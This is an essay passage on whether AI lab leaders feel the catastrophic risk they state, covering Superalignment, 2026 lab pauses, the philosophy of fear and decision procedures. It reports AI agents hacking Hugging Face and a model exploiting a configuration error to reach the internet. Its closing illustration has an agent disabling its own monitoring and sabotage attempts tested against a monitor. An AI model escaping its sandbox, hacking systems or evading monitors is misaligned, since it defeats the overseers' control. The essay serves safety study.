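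Such optimism can be sincere but mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares compare lab leaders to a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of running into trouble at 20 percent, at worst. They also suspect that people who thought alignment was very hard didn't start AI companies, so the field ended up with leaders who had found some reason to think it would be all right. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

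An optimistic lab leader who came to feel the risk fully would spend more on safety and check his reasons for optimism, but would not stop building AI unless he lost confidence in those reasons. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't easily test that promise unless the company says what evidence would convince it.

If leaders instead keep building because they don't feel the danger, then a frightening experience that taught them nothing new should be enough to change their decisions. This is hard to test because most frightening experiences at a lab also teach people something.

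### Superalignment and shorter tests

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year project. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that it never came close to receiving its 20 percent share of computing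 power. In September 2026, ten months before the four years were due to end, Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

A gap between stated risk and felt urgency could explain the broken promise. In 2023, superintelligence was years away, but customers wanted the processors immediately. A leader who said the danger was serious could have refused one request after another without deciding to abandon the team. Competition for customers and office politics explain the refusals just as well, since Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's leaders have not published their reasons for each refusal. The case does show that people may not keep a promise to address a danger even when the danger is extreme, at least if they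 can delay without anyone noticing.

OpenAI also shortened its safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the testing of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said automation had made its tests more efficient.

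These schedules could mean that launch dates feel real to leaders in a way that catastrophes don't. But someone can put the risk from future AI at 25 percent and the risk from GPT-4o at almost zero, in which case a short test of GPT-4o doesn't conflict with his estimate. A leader shortening the tests of a model that he himself thought might be catastrophic would be much stronger evidence of a gap, but the reports don't establish that anyone did this.

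### The summer of 2026

On July 28, 2026, staff of several competing labs published the statement mentioned earlier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to slow automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signers. The signers didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said, "they don't want a pause".

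The statement came after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. David Krueger, an AI researcher outside the labs, guessed that many people had signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness". If he is right, some senior people at the labs felt some urgency, but he was guessing at other people's motives. Signing also closely fits the race explanation, because it commits nobody to act before the others do. In a comment on the statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need to pace development "at some point in the future".

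Within three weeks, OpenAI slowed down on its own. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that it also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. One reason was the Hugging Face attack, which had caught OpenAI officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Another was tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

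A second pause followed that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, overhauled its security, and had resumed training by October 24.

These pauses count against the strong form of the race argument, in which no lab can risk stopping alone for even a few weeks. They don't necessarily show that leaders' fear had caught up with their beliefs. Both pauses followed events that people could picture, but those events also revealed holes in OpenAI's security, which a completely calm manager would stop work to repair. The tests on Astra also contributed to the August pause, even though a test score isn't vivid. According to Nolan, OpenAI had pledged to halt development at the "critical" level of risk until it had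 better controls, so leaders may have paused partly to follow a rule they had written earlier, which wouldn't require any new sense of urgency.

The resumptions don't show that the fear wore off, because a leader who paused to repair a defect would also restart once it was repaired. Restarting with the defect still there, because the incident no longer seemed so alarming, would be harder to defend. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to compare the conditions OpenAI set for restarting with what it had achieved by the time it restarted.

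### Six weeks in the autumn

Amodei called for slower development in his September essay, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the leaders of other large AI companies soon joined him. In Part 2, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

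Lifland's group estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive as a result. Its model gave a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Amodei had also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic did this for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

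Six weeks is long compared with Anthropic's lead over its rivals but very short compared with the time left before dangerous AI. Judging the decision by the 2 to 3 days alone would be unfair, because Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work might reduce the risk without changing the date. But when he calls the delay substantial, he is measuring it against competitors. A leader focused on the catastrophe would presumably also want to know how much safer the six weeks would make people.

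Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. If the delay is real, it is evidence against the view that leaders care only about money and the view that they respond only to frightening events at their own companies. It doesn't show that Amodei was afraid, since a calm person with high standards could have made the same choice.

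Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's. If he was right and such understanding affects decisions, Anthropic should have needed less provocation to slow down. That is roughly what happened, since OpenAI paused after its own models broke out and Anthropic delayed without a comparable incident. But Anthropic had just watched OpenAI's troubles and had discovered milder incidents of its own, and it also kept competing. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of felt urgency from the other differences between them.

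Amodei's change of mind is the most interesting case because his stated estimates had stayed between 10 and 30 percent since 2022. In September he wrote that pausing AI had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He said he now wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. These new facts may well fully explain the change. If his estimate rose along with his concern, he was learning from new evidence in the ordinary way. If he would have said 25 percent both before and after the attack, he could still have learned that slowing down had become more useful, but it would also be more plausible that he had started to feel a risk he already believed in.

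## How much urgency to feel, and how to decide well without it

A researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20 percent and feels calm could try to frighten herself, or she could leave her feelings alone and change how she decides. Frightening herself makes sense only if fear is the right response to the danger or would make her work better.

### When fear fits

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object is the way the emotion presents it, so fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) takes danger to mean a probability, above zero but short of certainty, of harm to something the person values. An emotion can be warranted without being fitting. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes she has won the lottery has good grounds for joy but nothing to be joyful about.

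On this account, a researcher with good grounds for her 20 percent estimate also has good grounds for fear. This holds even if the outcome is already settled, with advanced AI either controllable or not and people just not knowing which. Blatter imagines an investor whose broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, and whose phone then dies. The money is already gone or safe, so no real chance of harm remains, but fear is warranted until the investor finds out. If harm is guaranteed, Blatter thinks dread or despair fits better than fear, though he admits this is more controversial.

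The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and argued that people have a duty to be afraid. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he wrote that distant harms to future people don't frighten anyone spontaneously, so people must first picture these harms and then summon a fear to match. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) examines this claim. A parent who tells a child not to fear monsters under the bed means only that fear doesn't fit, since there are no monsters, whereas Jonas asks people to produce a feeling they don't have.

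A fitting emotion may still be bad to have. Schönherr's *Two problems of fitting grief* discusses an evil dictator who promises not to torture you if you admire her. This gives you an excellent reason to admire her, but it doesn't make her admirable. Similarly, a researcher may have excellent reasons to stay calm, because fear would keep her awake and spoil her experiments, but those reasons don't make the danger any smaller.

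### Grief that ends before its reason does

In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) describes his grief after his mother died suddenly at 55. He had expected to grieve for as long as she mattered to him, but within a few weeks he was living more or less as before. His reason for grieving was that she had died, and that hasn't changed. If grief responds to reasons, he seems to be ignoring one, but he doesn't think he is doing anything wrong.

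Marušić thinks it is good for people to stop grieving, since they have jobs to do and children to look after and endless grief would wreck their lives, but that this doesn't make the death less of a loss. He concludes that reasons for grief do expire, and that nobody can fully understand why. A griever can attend to the person she has lost or see herself as going through a process of recovery, but he thinks she can't combine the two views.

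A researcher who was terrified in 2023 and is calm today, though her risk estimate hasn't changed, faces a similar puzzle. The comparison with grief is imperfect, because a death is permanent while the danger from AI can shrink, and if it did, it would make sense for her to be less afraid. Fear might also help to prevent a catastrophe, whereas grief can't bring anyone back.

Peet and Pitcovski, in *Emotion, Attention, and Reason*, offer a solution that suits the researcher better. They begin with someone counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She takes in other evidence too, such as evidence about a musician playing down the street, but would lose count if she stopped to draw every conclusion it supports. Nobody would call her irrational for ignoring it. Peet and Pitcovski think evidence demands a response only while a person has it in mind, if at all, and that practical reasons can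 properly determine what she has in mind. They say the same of emotions. Someone with good reason to be angry at a friend who never repaid a loan can still enjoy an evening with that friend without thinking of the money.

A researcher who is debugging code or dancing at a wedding is therefore not failing to respond to the danger. She has less of an excuse if she feels nothing while writing a report on how AI could kill everyone. Peet and Pitcovski also allow that moral reasons can affect what people should pay attention to, so someone who approves the release of new models can't simply avoid ever thinking about the risk.

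### Detaching the grim-o-meter

Soares is as sure of the danger as anyone, but he advises people not to let their mood follow it. He thinks many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" that they feel they should match to the state of the world. They become a little grimmer when they hear of an earthquake, and may feel guilty if they can't stay grim for long enough. But the meter has perhaps seven settings, or twelve at best, which is far too few to reflect the state of a world with billions of people. Anyone who set it honestly might have to leave it at the maximum for life.

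He recommends using it locally instead, so that people get grimmer when the work in front of them gets harder and relax when they have a chance to rest. They can look at what is wrong with the world, draw resolve from it, and then go on a picnic. His series *Replacing Guilt* similarly aims to help people work for a better future without feeling guilty or falling apart.

Soares's point about the settings is strong, because fear responds so weakly to probability that nobody could adjust it to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. But his advice assumes that people already have the resolve to act, so it suits someone who is constantly at maximum alarm better than someone who has never felt any.

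Carlsmith thinks people who say they believe something, but don't feel or act as though they do, should wonder why. But he warns against always trying to make catastrophe more vivid. He considers staying motivated and avoiding depression a separate skill, and thinks the right balance differs from person to person.

Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work in the "Fast World", where AI transforms everything within a few years, but live in the "Slow World", where there is plenty of time. She can bear the Fast World for minutes or hours. She admits that the Slow World is a form of denial, but when a friend gets engaged, she wants to share the friend's hope of decades together without silently counting down the years. She also thinks feeling that time is short leads people to make impulsive choices. Her approach could go wrong if she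 began to assume the Slow World at work too, because her research plans would then rely on years she doesn't expect to have.

### Dread that feeds itself

Valentine, a longtime member of the online forum LessWrong, believes that many people there feel too much dread, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, from mid-2025, he accepts that the danger is a real concern. But he suspects that some very clever people carry pain from infancy, before they could understand it, and express it by describing the world as horrifying. When others in the same state agree, it feels a little like being comforted, but the pain remains, so they describe the world in even darker terms. A friend of his compared the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops.

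He also doubts that frightening people is a good strategy. He says it makes sense in a burning house, but in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves everyone exhausted and scared without stopping the house from sinking. He blames two decades of this strategy for burnout, deceit and contempt for outsiders. As a remedy, he proposed a "stop loss", named after investors' orders to sell if a price falls to a set level. If the situation in January 2028 felt basically as it did when he wrote, the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom.

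Many readers objected to the date. One wrote that most people he knew with fairly short timelines expected the crucial period around 2032 to 2037, so Valentine's plan made no sense under about 80 percent of the predictions people had registered. Another thought the advice was backward and people should relax now and sprint when the end is near. Several didn't recognize themselves in the description. One had worked about equally hard since 2015 and expected to continue even if the danger moved 5 years closer or 15 years further away. Another complained that the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on whether Hinton and Bengio were held as babies. But one reader knew a student who believed everyone had to go at full speed or die, took on far too much work, and had a complete breakdown.

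The remark about babies is a fair defense of the arguments for danger, but Valentine had already granted that people can name a real problem and still feel more dread than it warrants. His theory about infancy is much weaker, and he concedes it would be hard to disprove. One reader suggested a partial test: giving people a standard mood questionnaire to see whether they feel worse after becoming convinced of the risk. Nobody seems to have done this. Since Valentine wrote, AI agents have broken out of a lab and hacked another company, so at least some of the later alarm had a cause outside the community.

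### What fear does to work

Many people believe that performance is best at a moderate level of stress. They often draw this as an upside-down U and name it after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published an experiment on mice in 1908. The mice had to learn to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they got an electric shock. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, a medium shock worked best. Only a few mice took part in each version, and Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock without measuring fear. Karl Halvor Teigen's 1994 history of the curve describes how later psychologists restated the finding in terms of arousal, anxiety and motivation. The experiment is weak support for any claim about how frightened a researcher should be.

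Tim Moran (2016), in *Anxiety and Working Memory Capacity*, combined results from about 22,000 people and found that the more anxious ones scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on tests of working memory. The anxiety may not have caused the difference. Still, research requires people to keep many things in mind at once, so the finding gives no reason to expect that frightening a calm researcher would help her think better.

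Fear is more useful for getting people to take a specific step. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. Messages worked better if they also assured people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help. They also worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, so fear may be less useful for sustaining a research career.

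To believe they can act on a danger, people need to be confident both that they can take a step and that it will reduce the danger. A smoker thinking of quitting can have both kinds of confidence. Someone worried about the climate can give up meat, but this will barely help, and she can't impose a carbon tax by herself. According to one influential theory, people who feel threatened but see no effective response will try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. Tannenbaum's finding that fear didn't backfire counts against a strong version of this theory.

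Most safety researchers are closer to the meat eater's position than the smoker's. An evaluator can finish her test, but one test will hardly change humanity's chances. Kurth, in *Fear, Pathology, and Feelings of Agency*, notes that fear of heat waves can spur both activism and denial, and tries to explain this by how able people feel to meet the threat. Kurth and Pihkala (2022), in *Eco-anxiety*, ask how anxiety about the environment might be valuable. They distinguish it from fear because it concerns threats that are uncertain and not imminent. Mild anxiety of this kind may suit AI risk better than terror does, if it leads a researcher to recheck a doubtful result.

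Research links burnout more firmly to working conditions than to fear of catastrophe. A 2011 meta-analysis by Gene Alarcon found more burnout among people whose jobs demanded a lot and gave them few resources, such as control over their work. Toon Taris's 2006 review of studies that measured performance objectively found a correlation of −0.22 between exhaustion and how well people did their main duties, though only five studies had tested this. One of Valentine's readers suggested that people burn out when their effort stops producing results they can enjoy, not simply because they work a lot. That is a particular problem in AI safety, where success means a catastrophe doesn't happen. A manager would probably get more from her staff by giving them a clear task and the means to finish it than by frightening them.

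### Comparing options side by side

If fear is a poor guide to priorities, a team can use procedures that work whether or not anyone is afraid, such as comparing options side by side before discussing any of them separately. Christopher Hsee, who co-wrote the electric-shock study, tested this kind of comparison in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) with two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary would pay an average of $24 for the newer-looking one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both would pay $19 for the newer-looking one and $27 for the torn one. Those who saw only one could easily tell that a torn cover was bad, but they had no second number to help them judge whether 20,000 entries was a lot.

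Many Labs 2, which failed to reproduce the movie-star result, did reproduce a related finding of Hsee's. When each person judged only one gift, a friend who gave a $45 scarf was rated more generous than one who gave a $55 coat, because $45 is expensive for a scarf and $55 is cheap for a coat.

A safety team could list every project in one table and estimate how much risk each would remove. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points seems less negligible next to a project that would cut it by 0.001. The method fails if the best option isn't in the table, and teams may easily leave out an unwelcome one, such as delaying a release. A comparison can also change people's judgments without changing their priorities, as it did when Coleman and colleagues asked people about the loss of a city before asking about extinction.

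### Asking about one person first

In a 2013 paper, Hsee and his colleagues also introduced a method called unit asking. A fundraiser asks donors how much they would give to help one needy child, then how much they would give to help a group of, say, 20. Donors who answered both questions gave more to the group than donors who answered only the second, including when the donations were real. Those who had named a sum for one child probably found it awkward to offer little more for 20. Karlsson and colleagues replicated the effect in 2020.

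The team leader who was reluctant to request $20 million for a monitoring system that would cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent could use a version of this. She could first ask how much it is worth to reduce one stranger's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The US government values a life at $10 million, which makes that reduction worth $1,000. Even if she values it at only one dollar, the same protection for 8 billion people is worth $8 billion, or 400 times the cost of the system.

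She has to do this multiplication on paper, because unit asking raises people's second answer without making them multiply. Multiplying also doesn't check whether the system would really cut the risk by 0.01 points. Almost any benefit looks enormous when multiplied by 8 billion, so a useless project could pass as easily as a good one. The method is best for keeping people from rejecting a project just because its effect on each person seems small.

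### Concrete scenarios

*AI 2027* gives people something to picture by describing, month by month, how clumsy AI agents might become systems that automate AI research during a race between the United States and China. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control. Valentine wondered whether the writers had chosen such an early date to scare people. One of them replied that the date had been an honest estimate. By the time of that reply, this writer saw a 50 percent chance that AI that capable would arrive by the end of 2028.

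A team can use a scenario like this to look for decisions it would regret, but should be careful about using it to estimate probabilities. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students imagined catching a disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Someone who tries and fails to picture an AI takeover may therefore become less worried without good reason.

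Detail can mislead professionals too. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were typically about three times as high, although its scenario is only one of the ways relations could end. A team that reads *AI 2027* should therefore write down its risk estimates beforehand, and change them afterward only if someone can name a fact or argument that was new to them.

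### Bets and written forecasts

Writing forecasts down keeps people from misremembering them. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A researcher who thinks "I always expected this" after an incident may be making the same mistake.

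Before a major test, each member of a team can write down how likely she thinks each result is and what probability of catastrophe she would give after seeing it. She can then apply the two checks described earlier: the average of those later estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, should equal her present estimate, and she should think it at most 50 percent likely that her estimate will ever double. Small bets between colleagues can also expose forecasts that people don't hold. Someone who says she is 80 percent sure that a safety test will be ready by March should be glad to bet on it at even odds.

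Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that brief training in probability and working in teams made forecasters more accurate in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. But the questions in such tournaments have answers within months or a few years, and skill at answering them may not extend to estimating the chance of extinction. A forecast also has no effect unless someone has decided what to do if it comes true.

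### Thresholds set in advance

A threshold is a rule that says what a person or company will do if a certain thing happens. The simplest version is a personal plan such as "if it is seven o'clock on Monday, I will go running". Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. Publication bias may have inflated this figure, and the result may not apply to companies, which can lose a market to a competitor by keeping to a threshold.

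Valentine's stop loss is also a threshold, but a weak one. Most of the forecasts it was meant to test were consistent with a quiet 2028, so reaching that date would reveal little about whether they were wrong. A good threshold depends on an outcome that people who disagree predict differently.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contains the best-known thresholds set by an AI company. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and specified protections for each level. Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities grew faster than it could put the protections in place.

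In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to release its new model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter protections, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for those protections, which no longer had to cover theft of the model's weights by some of its own employees. In February 2026, it adopted a new version of the policy without the original promise to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

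That may be true, but Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise, so it could have considered the argument then. It kept its commitments when they required extra work, but it rewrote the most demanding one before having to carry it out. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 seems to have been a new decision rather than the result of a limit set years before.

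OpenAI's record is also mixed. In April 2025 it revised its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones. Its August 2026 pause over Astra was consistent with its pledge to stop at the "critical" level of risk, but it released the model 16 days later. It fully kept the pledge only if its controls were good enough by then, and the framework leaves that decision to OpenAI's own leaders.

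Companies can always change a rule they wrote themselves, sometimes for good reasons. It would be harder for them to change it merely because it had become burdensome if changes took effect only after a waiting period and someone with no stake in the launch decided whether a model had crossed the rule's threshold.

### One routine, as an illustration

This routine, illustrated with an invented team and figures, combines several of the methods. Five evaluators at a frontier lab meet once a quarter to choose a project. Each first writes down her probability that AI kills everyone by 2040, without seeing the others' answers or their faces. They write 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40 percent. They then put the possible projects in a table, without trying to agree on a number.

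| Project | Chance it works | Share of the risk it removes if it works | Expected share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on a popular benchmark | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Monitor for AI agents inside the lab | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Test for hidden goals | 10% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The monitor is the best choice for all five people, because the ranking of the projects doesn't depend on how large each person thinks the total risk is. Two of the five had favored the paper, which was almost sure to succeed.

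Someone objects that a 0.04 percent reduction in the risk isn't worth three months' work. If the total risk is 10 percent, that reduction would lower each person's chance of dying by 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 25,000. Valued at a dollar per person, it is worth $8 billion, far more than five salaries for a quarter. This calculation depends on the 0.1 percent in the table, so the team asks a colleague from another team to argue that the figure is too high. If it were ten times too high, the test for hidden goals would be the best project.

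They then spend half an hour imagining that an agent has switched off its own monitoring and nobody has noticed for a week. They realize that their design sends no alert when the monitor stops, so they add one. They leave their probabilities alone, because imagining the failure gave them no new evidence about the risk.

Before testing the monitor, the team writes a rule and gets the head of the lab to sign it. They will hide 100 attempts at sabotage in the agents' records. If the monitor catches fewer than 90, the lab will not give its agents wider access for at least four weeks. A manager from outside the product group will confirm the count. The team can change the limit for later tests but not for this one. Each member also writes down how many attempts she expects the monitor to catch, and the median is 93.

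The monitor catches 84 of the 100 attempts. The product manager says this is much better than the old monitor, customers are waiting, and nobody in the room seems especially worried. Under the rule, the team still holds the agents back for four weeks. During that time, the team finds out which 16 attempts the monitor missed and why their forecast was nine too high.
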